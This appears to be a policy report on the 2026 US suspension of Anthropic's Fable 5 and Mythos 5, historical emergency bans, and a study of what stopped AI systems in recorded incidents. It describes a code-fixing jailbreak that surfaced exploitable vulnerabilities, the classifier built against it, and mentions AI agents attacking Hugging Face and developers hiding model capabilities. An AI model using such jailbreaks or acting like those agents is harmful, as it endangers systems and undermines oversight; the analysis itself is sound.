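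The case for acting first is better than the order's clumsy drafting suggests. On Friday afternoon nobody could be sure how much else the same approach would unlock. Taking a three-day-old product offline for a weekend loses the company money and goodwill, but leaving it up could help someone attack a hospital or a bank. Officials also already had a grievance against Anthropic. A couple of weeks earlier they had threatened export controls after learning that it had given Mythos to a foreign entity with ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the entity was a global telecom company and that Anthropic revoked its access without needing a threat. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) also lists concern about unauthorised Chinese access among the reported causes of the order.

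In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic described the jailbreak as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said that the vulnerabilities it had seen were minor and already known, and that no jailbreak it knew of had led to harm. It argued that a rule requiring recalls over narrow jailbreaks would halt new releases across the industry.

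Later tests support that description. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one exploit demonstration. If a Chinese model can find these vulnerabilities, barring foreigners from Fable 5 did not keep that capability from China.

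Anthropic ran those tests and had an interest in the result, but outsiders agreed with the company. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions ordinary defenders ask. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter saying that other leading models had the same issue, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). The letter had over 40 signatures by Sunday evening, and Fortune counted more than 125 two days later.

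Anthropic has since proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google among its partners, a scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. It scores four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily someone could discover it

Amazon's finding would score high for discoverability, because asking a model to fix some code needs no skill and anyone might stumble on it, but very low for what it adds to existing tools. The main uncertainty on June 12 was whether similar requests would unlock more harmful behaviour, which no one could tell from a single report. By June 30 Anthropic still knew of no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviour.

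Anthropic looks right on the technical question, but it may still have been wrong to keep the model online while the government checked. Mowshowitz calls the order about as stupid as it could have been, yet in *The Once And Future Fable #3* he argues that Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down, and that the White House needs the power to demand this when it has a good reason.

The government also never settled on what would end the ban. Sacks said fixing the jailbreak would be enough. But on the night of the order, an official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security systems, perhaps within weeks. No change to Fable 5 could have met that condition. The letter mentioned neither condition.

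### Was this the panic that critics had predicted?

Thierer, a critic of technopanics, called the order "truly outrageous". He asked how officials planned to verify every user of the model, and he saw the order as part of a larger shift of control over computing to Washington. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, was baffled that the administration was loosening controls on advanced chips for China while cutting Britain off from American models.

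Some critics also blamed Anthropic. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that Yann LeCun, formerly head of AI research at Meta, attributed the affair to Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering" and added that one reaps what one sows. Two days before the order, Amodei had published an essay asking for mandatory outside testing of frontier models and for the government to be able to block dangerous ones. LeCun has a point about what led to the order, since Sacks's statement relied heavily on Anthropic's own warnings about Mythos. But his argument is much weaker as a justification for the order, because Amodei had asked for safeguards against arbitrary decisions and political favouritism, and supporting regulation on those terms did not mean accepting a shutdown without explanation.

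The order has several marks of a rushed rule. Less than a day passed between Jassy's call and the letter. The legal provision about military intelligence did not match a ban on all foreigners. By locking out Anthropic's foreign staff, the government also risked excluding researchers who could have fixed the problem. Sources told Axios that officials had acted hastily and too broadly when they needed a precise measure, and that bad personal relations made things worse.

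But it is a poor example of a public panic. Voters had not demanded the ban, and measures of public concern about AI barely moved that summer. A few officials acted on a report about one product, and they lifted the ban in under three weeks. Haste and mistrust explain the episode better than mass fear, though Thierer could fairly reply that years of alarming talk had made those officials quick to assume the worst.

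The order encouraged some campaigners for stronger action. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute said it refuted the idea that governments would never hinder AI. His colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky declined to celebrate and said he couldn't yet tell whether the result would be good or bad.

### How the models came back

Mowshowitz wrote at the time that Anthropic could be done by Monday morning if the government only wanted that one jailbreak closed, but it took until the end of the month. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, and a U.S. official told Axios that the company wanted to prove it had already resolved everything. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency judged its changes insufficient and demanded more.

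The main change was a new classifier that Anthropic trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the system notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. The classifier also causes more false alarms during routine coding. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and computing power for the government's own tests.

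Access returned in steps, and OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, got caught up in the same process.

| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Public release | Selected security partners | Not yet released |
| June 12 | Withdrawn from everyone | Withdrawn from everyone | Not yet released |
| June 26 | Still offline | Back at selected U.S. organisations | Limited preview for selected partners |
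| July 1 | Back worldwide | Selected U.S. organisations | Limited preview |
| July 9 | Available | Selected partners | Public release |

More than 100 American companies and federal agencies were the first to regain Mythos 5, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The June 26 letter also exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's from the licence requirement for that model. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30. Partners outside the United States waited longer for Mythos 5 because Anthropic was still negotiating their access with the government.

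### The request to OpenAI

On June 25, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 at launch. It was the first time the U.S. government had asked an American AI company to limit a model before release. OpenAI agreed, and the next day it opened the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI argued that such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders.

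Government specialists tested the model while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released it to the public on July 9, thirteen days after the preview. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had made "many changes" during the process and praised the government's technical ability.

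Whether OpenAI had a real choice is debatable. In another Axios *Scoop* (2026), from July 8, a White House official insisted that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release. Perez agrees that the delay rested on voluntary agreements. But OpenAI had just seen a rival turn down an informal request and lose its best models the same day. At the July hearing, Kessler said companies now know that his bureau has tools to limit a model's spread if they don't follow the voluntary route. A person familiar with the matter had already described this to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime" the day after the June letter.

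The administration had at least the outline of a consistent standard. In June an official said that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. OpenAI measured its flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, as competitive with the earlier Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill. With a published threshold, both companies would have known whether the rule covered their models before they finished them. Mayer Brown suggests a similar approach, an entry on the export control list that would apply to every developer.

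### Users, defenders and allies

Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It had been out for three days, so that number presumably includes everyone who could have used it. Few of them can have come to depend on it in that time, and Anthropic's older models kept running during the shutdown. When Fable 5 came back, some users complained that it refused basic biology questions and restricted more coding tasks than before. Others objected to a new cap on how much of their subscription they could use on it.

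The loss was probably more serious for security teams because, by Anthropic's account, Mythos 5 finds software flaws better than nearly any human expert. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the withdrawal set back the cyber defences of allied countries. The open letter argued that the order hurt defenders more than attackers. That is plausible, since attackers could also switch to other models, but neither its signatories nor the government estimated how many flaws went unrepaired or how many attacks were prevented. The order did not affect the older Mythos Preview, which 200 institutions in 15 countries had received for testing, according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic's AI models further strains alliances* (2026). Anthropic said that access to its other models would continue, so those institutions may have kept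 most of what they had.

Rival developers had nearly three weeks to win over customers, but there are no figures on how many switched. Mowshowitz pointed out that if the government restricts the models that look most capable, a developer has a reason to play down or hide what its next model can do.

Allied politicians reacted strongly. *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) notes calls for European independence in AI from politicians as far apart as the centrist French presidential candidate Gabriel Attal and the Dutch nationalist Geert Wilders. Bruno Retailleau, another French candidate, wrote that a country that depends on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". Politicians in Britain and Canada said much the same. Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* reports that some now described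 access to frontier models as critical infrastructure.

The American government shares that worry about its own suppliers. A week before the order, the administration issued NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum on AI and national security. It tells agencies to make sure that no company can disable an AI system their personnel rely on without the government's knowledge and approval. Just Security points out that Washington then compelled Anthropic to do exactly this to America's allies. If agencies carry out the memorandum, a developer will also be unable to shut down the military's copies on its own, even if it finds a fault in the model.

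US allies can do little in the short term about their dependence on American models. A European model would have helped in June only if it had been better than Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which Europeans could still use. Over several years, though, the order may weaken the power it demonstrated by leading other countries to build capable models that Washington can't withdraw with a letter.

### How far one letter reached

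The order easily met several of the conditions for a working shutdown. Officials knew who ran the models, had enough authority to frighten the company, and needed to contact only one firm, because Anthropic controlled access to every copy customers used. A government can evidently get a hosted model switched off worldwide within hours.

Even so, the letter had a worldwide effect only because Anthropic could not verify its users' citizenship. If it had been able to, it could have complied and kept serving Americans, including any American attacker. Developers now have a strong reason to build citizenship checks, which would make a similar letter less effective at shutting a model down.

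The abilities described in Amazon's report remained available throughout because other public models had them too. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) concludes from the reversal that this made the restriction difficult to sustain. But officials lifted the controls after Anthropic had made the changes they asked for, which suggests a simpler explanation. The more advanced skills of Mythos 5, however, may have been unavailable to nearly everyone for two weeks. How long a shutdown could keep such skills scarce depends on how quickly other models catch up.

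Anthropic's obedience is also limited evidence of how other companies would respond. Anthropic resisted a request and contested the reasons, but it never defied the order. It is an American firm with federal contracts, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public, as Bove notes. A developer abroad would have had less to lose by ignoring Lutnick, and one that had already published its weights could not have usefully complied.

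The order also did not have to stop anything in progress. Nobody had reported an attack that used the jailbreak, and the models did nothing to avoid being switched off. Officials had time to argue over a classifier for nearly three weeks because the danger was still hypothetical.

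## What earlier emergency bans did, on chatbots and on other technologies

Three years before the June 2026 order, an Italian regulator led OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT from Italy. People in neighbouring countries kept their access, so economists could measure the block's effects by comparing the two groups. Emergency bans on oil drilling, nuclear power and genetic engineering are old enough that we know how they ended and, in some cases, have estimates of their costs.

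### Italy's block of ChatGPT

On March 20, 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, received a report of a breach involving ChatGPT users' conversations and subscribers' payment information, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. Ten days later its president issued an urgent order on his own authority, and the other members ratified it on April 8. He used Article 58 of the European Union's privacy law, the GDPR. That article lets a national regulator temporarily limit how a company processes personal data.

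The order did not mention switching the chatbot off. But ChatGPT can't answer Italian users without processing what they type, so OpenAI disabled access from Italy.

On April 3, OpenAI offered to meet the regulator, and they held a video conference two days later. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) then set nine conditions, seven of them due by April 30. OpenAI had to explain how it trains its models on personal data, let people object to that use, and correct or delete false information about them. It could no longer claim that its contract with users justified training on their data. It also had to ask Italian users their age. The other two conditions, a plan for proper age verification and a public information campaign in the Italian media, had separate deadlines.

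OpenAI restored the service on April 28, two days early. Fortune (2023) reported that the company had added information to its website about how it collects and uses training data. The changes to the product were real but modest, since a child can get past an age question by lying.

It is unsettled whether OpenAI met all nine conditions. In November 2024 the Garante fined it €15 million, alleging among other things that it had no age verification system and had never launched the information campaign. The Court of Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains that the court did not examine the allegations and found that the case belonged to the Irish regulator, because OpenAI's European base is in Ireland. In spring 2023 OpenAI had no recognised European base, so any national regulator could act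 against it. To do so today, the Garante would have to rely on an exception for urgent measures.

Jeremy Bertomeu, who studied the block's effect on financial markets, complained in WashU's *A cautionary tale* (2023) that the regulator had acted without consulting affected parties or elected officials. He is right about how the block began, but within two weeks of the order OpenAI had a written list of what it needed to do. The Commerce Department's 2026 letter did not give Anthropic such a list.

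### What Italian programmers did without it

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), the first study of Italy's block on ChatGPT, compared over 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France who use GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing a finished version of some software fell by about 50% in the first two working days of the block, then recovered. However, only about 2.4% of these programmers released anything on a typical day, and broader measures of their output showed no significant change.

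The same economists replaced that paper a year later, and the 50% figure is now of historical interest only. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, followed more than 36,000 users, with Spain added to the comparison, over four working days before the block and four after it. Both papers use a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (Italy after − Italy before) − (other countries after − other countries before)

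Subtracting the change abroad removes the effects of anything that influenced all the countries at once, such as the approach of Easter. The method works only if, without the ban, Italian programmers would have followed the same trend as their neighbours.

On a typical day about 23% of users produced something, and the block changed this share by 0.6 percentage points, less than the standard error of 0.8. Italians did close fewer issues, which are bug reports and other tasks attached to a project. Less experienced programmers became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days, though the effect soon shrank. One explanation is that the ChatGPT of early 2023 gave beginners faulty code that they struggled to fix. The economists say ChatGPT may also just have distracted them.

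Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, reached a different conclusion about beginners. They tracked 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for sixteen weeks, covering the whole block and at least four weeks on either side. Output in Italy fell by 6.4% during the block, then returned to its old level. The newest quarter of users produced 15.2% less, while the output of more experienced users did not change significantly.

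Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the shorter period that Kreitmeir and Raschky studied. That can't fully explain it, because Bonabi and colleagues estimate a 7.9% fall in the first week alone. The studies also measured different outcomes, with one recording whether a person produced anything on a given day and the other counting how much they produced. The 6.4% loss was also uneven. Bonabi and colleagues found no significant effect in the second and third weeks, and the drop in the fourth coincided with Italy's April 25 holiday, which fell on a Tuesday. They adjusted for the number of working days, but not for people who took the Monday off as well. The block probably reduced Italian programmers' output for the month by a few percent at most.

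### Workarounds and substitutes

Many Italians looked for a way around the block. A virtual private network, or VPN, routes traffic through another country, so that websites treat the visitor as foreign. Kreitmeir and Raschky estimated that Italian searches for VPNs rose by 52 points on Google's 100-point index on the first working day and averaged 21 points above normal that week. The rise faded within days, because people had either found a workaround or given up.

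People who search for a VPN don't necessarily use one, so the economists also looked at Tor, a network that hides a user's location. The number of Italians entering Tor through unlisted access points, which are harder to block, rose by about 9%. That is a modest increase, and few people used Tor to begin with. Nobody has daily figures for VPN use itself.

The two teams disagree about whether Italians could have used another chatbot. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Claude and Google's Bard were still accessible. Bonabi and colleagues give European launch dates of July 2023 for Bard and May 2024 for Claude, which would mean neither was officially available. GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that completes code, kept working in Italy. But output fell both in programming languages that Copilot supported and in those it did not, so few people seem to have switched to it.

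The block did reduce use among at least one group of professionals. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, used software that detects AI-written text to study financial analysts' reports. During the block, Italian analysts relied on AI less and issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies. Their forecasts became less accurate, and the gap between buying and selling prices for shares widened. Kreitmeir and Raschky note that many employers forbid VPNs on office computers. This may explain why the block still had an effect at work when it was easy to avoid at home.

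### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

The Garante had less success with the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025. It gave the company 20 days to answer questions about what personal data its chatbot collected and where the company stored the data. DeepSeek replied within days, on January 30, that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante ordered an immediate limit on processing Italians' data the same day and announced the order in *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025). The announcement named no conditions for the chatbot's return.

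DeepSeek said it had removed its app from the app stores, according to Bird & Bird's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation*. But the company never accepted the regulator's authority, and the order could not affect other people's copies of DeepSeek's open-weight models.

South Korea asked for a narrower restriction and got more cooperation from DeepSeek. The company admitted that it had neglected some of the country's privacy rules, and on February 15 it suspended new downloads of its app. People who already had the app could keep using it, and anyone could still reach the chatbot through its website. The regulator explained in The Korea Daily's *Korea suspends DeepSeek app downloads over user data transfer to ByteDance* that a full ban could be controversial before it had established whether DeepSeek was at fault.

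In April, the regulator announced that DeepSeek had sent users' personal information to companies in China and the United States without their consent. This included the text of their prompts, which went to a Chinese firm, Beijing Volcano Engine. DeepSeek told the regulator that it had stopped sending prompts on April 10, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea data protection authority finds DeepSeek breached data privacy rules*. The app returned on April 28 with a privacy policy in Korean, after the company accepted some of the regulator's recommendations, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*.

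Two cases can't establish that a milder measure works better. DeepSeek had conceded the main point to the Koreans before the suspension began, but it denied that the Italians had any jurisdiction. The Korean measure also blocked little. It held back new users for ten weeks, while existing users' data remained exposed until DeepSeek chose to change its practices.

### Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

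In January 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexually explicit images of real women and children without their consent. Indonesia blocked it on January 10, and Malaysia followed the next day. Berry (2026) reported in *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images* that they were the first countries to do so.

Malaysia lifted its block after nearly two weeks, once it had confirmed that X, the social network that hosts Grok, had added further safeguards. Indonesia followed on February 1. Its communications ministry said it would keep checking those safeguards and threatened another suspension if it found violations, according to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026).

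The company did change the product, but other governments were pressing it too. RTHK's *Indonesia to restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026) reports that the European Union opened an investigation in late January and that the company restricted Grok's image generation and editing to paying subscribers. That restriction reduces the number of people who can make such images but does not stop subscribers from making them. xAI promised the Philippines a broader change, a version for the local market with no pornographic content, according to The News' *Indonesia says it will restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot*.

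Nobody seems to have measured whether Indonesians and Malaysians switched to VPNs or other image generators, or whether fewer abusive images circulated. Italy's order protected Italians by keeping their data away from OpenAI, but a national block on Grok is likely to protect victims of fake images poorly, because a man in another country could still use it to make a fake image of a woman in Jakarta. The Indonesian and Malaysian blocks probably did more good by putting pressure on the company than by protecting victims directly.

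### The drilling moratorium of 2010

The Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on April 20, 2010, killing eleven workers, and its well leaked for nearly three months. In late May, with oil still flowing, the U.S. Interior Department suspended drilling for six months in water deeper than 500 feet, which stopped work on 33 wells. It acted under an existing law that lets it halt offshore operations that threaten serious harm.

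Companies that supply the rigs sued, and on June 22 a federal judge, Martin Feldman, blocked the moratorium because the department had not justified treating every deepwater rig as dangerous after one had failed. The department had also published a safety report that made it seem that outside engineers had endorsed the moratorium. Several of them objected that they had reviewed the safety recommendations but not a blanket halt.

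The department issued a new suspension on July 12, which covered rigs according to their equipment, such as blowout preventers on the sea floor, rather than their depth. The department also gave fuller reasons, saying it wanted time to improve drilling safety, prepare to contain another blowout, and free up spill-response equipment already in use in the Gulf. The judge's ruling therefore led the department to justify the halt better, but hardly shortened it.

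The department lifted the suspension on October 12, seven weeks early, after issuing stricter rules on well design and safety management. Drilling took longer to resume because companies had to show that they could contain a deepwater blowout. They built equipment for capping a leaking well, which they had lacked in April, and regulators approved the first new deepwater well at the end of February 2011. Critics called the delay a second, unofficial moratorium, but it gave the industry a strong incentive to build that equipment.

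An early government estimate was that the halt could eliminate about 23,000 jobs. A review that September lowered the estimate to between 8,000 and 12,000 temporary losses, partly because many companies had kept their crews. Only a few rigs left for other countries, since moving one is slow and expensive and the owners expected the Gulf to reopen. Oil buyers could get supplies from elsewhere, so some of the risk of drilling presumably moved abroad with the production.

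### Germany's nuclear exit

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the cooling systems of the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. Within four days, Angela Merkel's government ordered Germany's seven oldest reactors to close for a three-month safety review. An eighth was already offline. Merkel had extended the reactors' lives only months earlier. Elections were less than two weeks away in Baden-Württemberg, a state with several reactors.

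Merkel's immediate closure of eight reactors was hurried, but her phase-out policy was largely a return to an earlier plan. A 2002 law had already committed Germany to phasing out nuclear power by the early 2020s. Germany's reactor safety commission reported in May that the plants were fairly robust, and an ethics commission recommended leaving nuclear power within a decade. That summer, parliament made the eight closures permanent and set closing dates for the other nine reactors. The last three closed in April 2023.

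Courts later ruled that the emergency order against the Biblis plant was unlawful, in part because officials had not given its owner a proper hearing. In 2021 the government agreed to pay the utilities about €2.4 billion to settle their claims over the nuclear exit as a whole. Neither the rulings nor the settlement reopened a reactor, which shows that a company can win in court years after an emergency shutdown and still be unable to reverse it.

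The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that the nuclear exit cost Germany about $12 billion a year. They trained a statistical model on hourly power-plant data to predict which plants would have run if the closed reactors had stayed open, and compared that with what happened. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the missing power. Over 70% of the cost came from around 1,100 deaths a year due to air pollution. The economists concluded that even large estimates of the savings from avoided accidents and nuclear waste were far smaller than the cost.

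Defenders of the exit object that Germany burned about a third less coal for electricity in 2019 than in 2010, while renewable power grew by more than nuclear power shrank. But if the reactors had kept running, the same wind and solar farms could have displaced more coal. A better reply is that Germany might not have built renewables so fast without a political commitment to end nuclear power by a set date, which a model of power-plant operations can't test. The estimated cost of the exit also depends on the value placed on a life and on the probability of a nuclear accident, which is hard to estimate because accidents are so rare. Some critics add that the European cap on carbon emissions offsets extra German emissions by forcing cuts elsewhere. That is a fair point about climate damage, but it doesn't apply to the soot that causes most of the estimated deaths.

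### The scientists who stopped themselves

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, making recombinant DNA. Some worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other would combine DNA from animal viruses with DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria.

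Researchers appear to have complied, though no law required them to. The request was narrow, since most of biology could continue, and the letter proposed a conference early the next year to decide what to do. About 140 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume most of the experiments under precautions matched to the risk, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the lab, but still ruled out the most dangerous work. In June 1976 the U.S. National Institutes of Health turned these principles into rules for the researchers it funded.

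The feared epidemics never came, and regulators relaxed the rules within a few years. James Watson, who had signed the letter, later regretted it and considered the danger imaginary. But the halt delayed only part of the field, for less than a year, and that delay would have been well worthwhile if the danger had been real. By 1978, researchers had made human insulin in bacteria.

The scientists' rules did not reassure the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT. In the summer of 1976 the council halted the riskier experiments within the city and appointed a panel of residents, most without scientific training, who questioned experts for months. In early 1977 the panel recommended letting the work continue with a few extra safeguards, and the council agreed and lifted the halt.

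### When a halt bought useful time

| Case | Stated way to end it | Who had to comply | What people could turn to |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | Seven conditions with a deadline | One company | VPNs, GitHub Copilot |
| DeepSeek in South Korea | Compliance with privacy rules | One company | The website and apps already installed |
| Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia | New safeguards | One company | VPNs, other image generators |
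| Deepwater drilling | An end date, with new safety rules in preparation | The operators of 33 wells | Oil from elsewhere |
| German reactors | A three-month limit but no safety test to pass | Four utilities | Coal and imported power |
| Recombinant DNA | A conference within months | Laboratories in a small field | Other experiments |

The stated conditions for ending a halt seem to matter most. OpenAI, the drilling companies and the biologists all knew roughly what would let them resume, so they spent the halt working on it. German utilities could do nothing to reopen their oldest reactors, because no level of safety would have satisfied the government. Perez points out that the law on stopping AI barely covers how a system should return to service. If a regulator shut down an AI developer's model, the developer could therefore have no way to get it back into service, like the German utilities.

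Visible equipment makes a halt easier to enforce but not more useful. Nobody can hide a nuclear reactor, and Germany's order achieved full compliance. But people still needed electricity and the nearest substitute was coal, so the harm shifted there. The biologists used equipment that any good laboratory owned, and an outsider would have had trouble catching anyone who broke the halt. It held because the field was small, its members knew one another, and most of them depended on a few public funders.

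How substitutes affect a ban depends on the ban's aim. Italy wanted to protect people's data, and a programmer who gave up on chatbots or used Copilot no longer sent data to ChatGPT. Germany wanted to protect the public from nuclear power, but the energy that replaced it also harmed people. A government that bans an AI model for helping hackers needs to know whether the remaining models help them just as much. In the case of the jailbreak that prompted the June 2026 order, the remaining models were just as helpful to hackers.

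### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The evidence from Italy mostly concerns average users, who matter most when the aim is privacy or consumer protection. If a block stopped 95% of Italians from using ChatGPT, it would protect those 95%. But if the danger is a cyberattack or a biological weapon, the few people determined enough to evade a block are also the ones a government most needs to stop. A block that was effective by the measures in the productivity studies could fail completely against them. None of the national blocks studied here was meant to stop such people, so they provide little evidence about whether a block could.

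The older bans also covered equipment that stayed in place, such as oil rigs and reactors. Open-weight models can be copied over the internet, and thousands of working copies could remain in private hands after a ban, so the closures of file-sharing services and botnets (networks of hijacked computers) are a closer comparison than a drilling ban.

AI also changes faster than the biologists' experiments did. The biologists took almost two years to get from their letter to federal rules, and the dangerous experiments stayed much the same in that time. At the rate METR reports, AI time horizons would grow more than eightyfold in the same length of time. A halt that covered every developer would slow that growth, but one that covered a single country or company might end with rules for models that competitors had long since surpassed.

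People in the AI industry have made appeals similar to Berg's letter. According to Perez, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies called in July 2026 for an international capacity to control the pace of automated AI development. In September, Amodei proposed outside evaluators working inside the companies and coordinated checkpoints as models become more capable, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the plan the same day. The biologists, however, stopped their own experiments before negotiating the rules. They risked little more than a delayed publication, whereas an AI company that stops alone could lose its customers to a rival.

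## What has stopped harmful AI systems in recorded incidents

Perez studied the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms from AI, and found that nothing stopped the system in about 80% of incidents. The database mostly covers deepfakes, biased scoring, defamation and other harms in which the AI acts with little autonomy. It was compiled too early to include the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which is much closer to what people have in mind when they ask for a kill switch.

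### How Perez counted stops

Perez used the May 2026 version of the database, which held 1,480 incidents. He developed his coding rules on 80 of them. Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then read the reports on the other 1,400 and answered questions he had fixed in advance, without seeing each other's answers. The first question was whether AI was central to the harm. Removing the 187 incidents where it wasn't left 1,213. The models also had to identify what stopped the system, if anything did, and judge whether anything could have stopped it.

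When the models disagreed, Perez either judged the case himself or applied a set of rules. He wrote the rules after looking at disagreements in a sample of 200 incidents, but registered them before settling the full set.

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of all incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 972 | 80.1% | |
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing a product | 76 | 6.3% | 32% |
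| An order from an agency or the executive | 58 | 4.8% | 24% |
| A court order | 41 | 3.4% | 17% |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 | 2.8% | 14% |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 | 2.6% | 13% |

Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of its release in 2016 because it was producing racist posts. In 2019 the U.S. aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after flight-control software contributed to two fatal crashes. A Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro in 2022.

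Technical cut-offs, the closest thing in the table to a kill switch, are the rarest kind of stop. Their rarity isn't good evidence that they fail, because if a factory robot halts when someone steps too close, nobody is hurt and probably nobody reports it. The database accepts near misses but doesn't label them consistently, so Perez could not say how many it contains.

### Harms that were already over

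The 80% figure is also not a failure rate for shutdowns, because in many incidents a shutdown would have come too late. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry that its cameras had failed to distinguish from a bright sky, killing its driver. No regulator could have intervened in time. A fake video can keep doing damage long after the model that made it has finished running. Perez does not say how many of the harms were over at once.

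Under Perez's rules, withdrawing a system after the harm is complete does not count as a stop. That rule is hard to apply consistently. When a security robot ran into a small child at a Californian shopping mall in 2016, the mall docked its robots within days, and Perez recorded no stop. But he recorded one when Uber suspended its self-driving tests in 2018 after one of its cars killed a pedestrian. In both cases a company took machines out of use after an injury, presumably to prevent another. He also credits a court with stopping Australia's automated "robodebt" system, although the government had already given up the disputed method. Counting every withdrawal as a stop would lower the 80% figure, though nobody has worked out by how much.

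### Missing powers and missing technology

Perez judged that somebody could have stopped the system in 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop. In the other 632, either the legal authority to require a stop or the technology to carry it out was missing. He classed no incident as impossible to stop in principle, but he counted a stop as possible even if it needed technology that nobody had built yet, such as better hazard detection for the Tesla.

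| | Legal authority missing | Technology missing | Legal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Type of harm** | | | |
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| **Autonomy of the system** | | | |
| None | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Assists a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agentic | 5 | 30 | 14% |

Legal authority was missing in 506 of the 632 cases, or 80%, which fits Perez's separate finding that few AI laws contain a binding stop requirement. But the 80% depends heavily on one coding rule. Perez told the models to class harms from AI-generated content that spreads through platforms, such as deepfakes, as legal gaps. He reasoned that victims mainly lack a law requiring someone to remove the material and a remedy that works across borders.

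Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 legal cases. As a test, Perez reclassified only the 78 cases that the rule had settled after a disagreement, which lowered the legal share to 68%. Reclassifying all 249 would lower it to about 41%. His rule is reasonable when a platform hosts the material and could delete it. But deleting a video does not affect the model that made it, so these cases provide little evidence about whether anyone could have shut a model down.

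His main example of a system that nobody had the authority to stop is also doubtful. American courts used COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, for years despite evidence that it was inaccurate and racially skewed. When a defendant challenged its use in Wisconsin, the state's Supreme Court let judges keep using the scores at sentencing, with some cautions. The judges seem to have had the power to stop using COMPAS and chosen not to.

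The finding about physical harm doesn't depend on the deepfake rule, but the category covers more than vehicles and robots. Of the 51 physical harms where technology was missing, 15 involved vehicles, nine involved robots, and 18 involved chatbots and similar systems, mostly cases of self-harm or bad medical advice.

### How well the two models agreed

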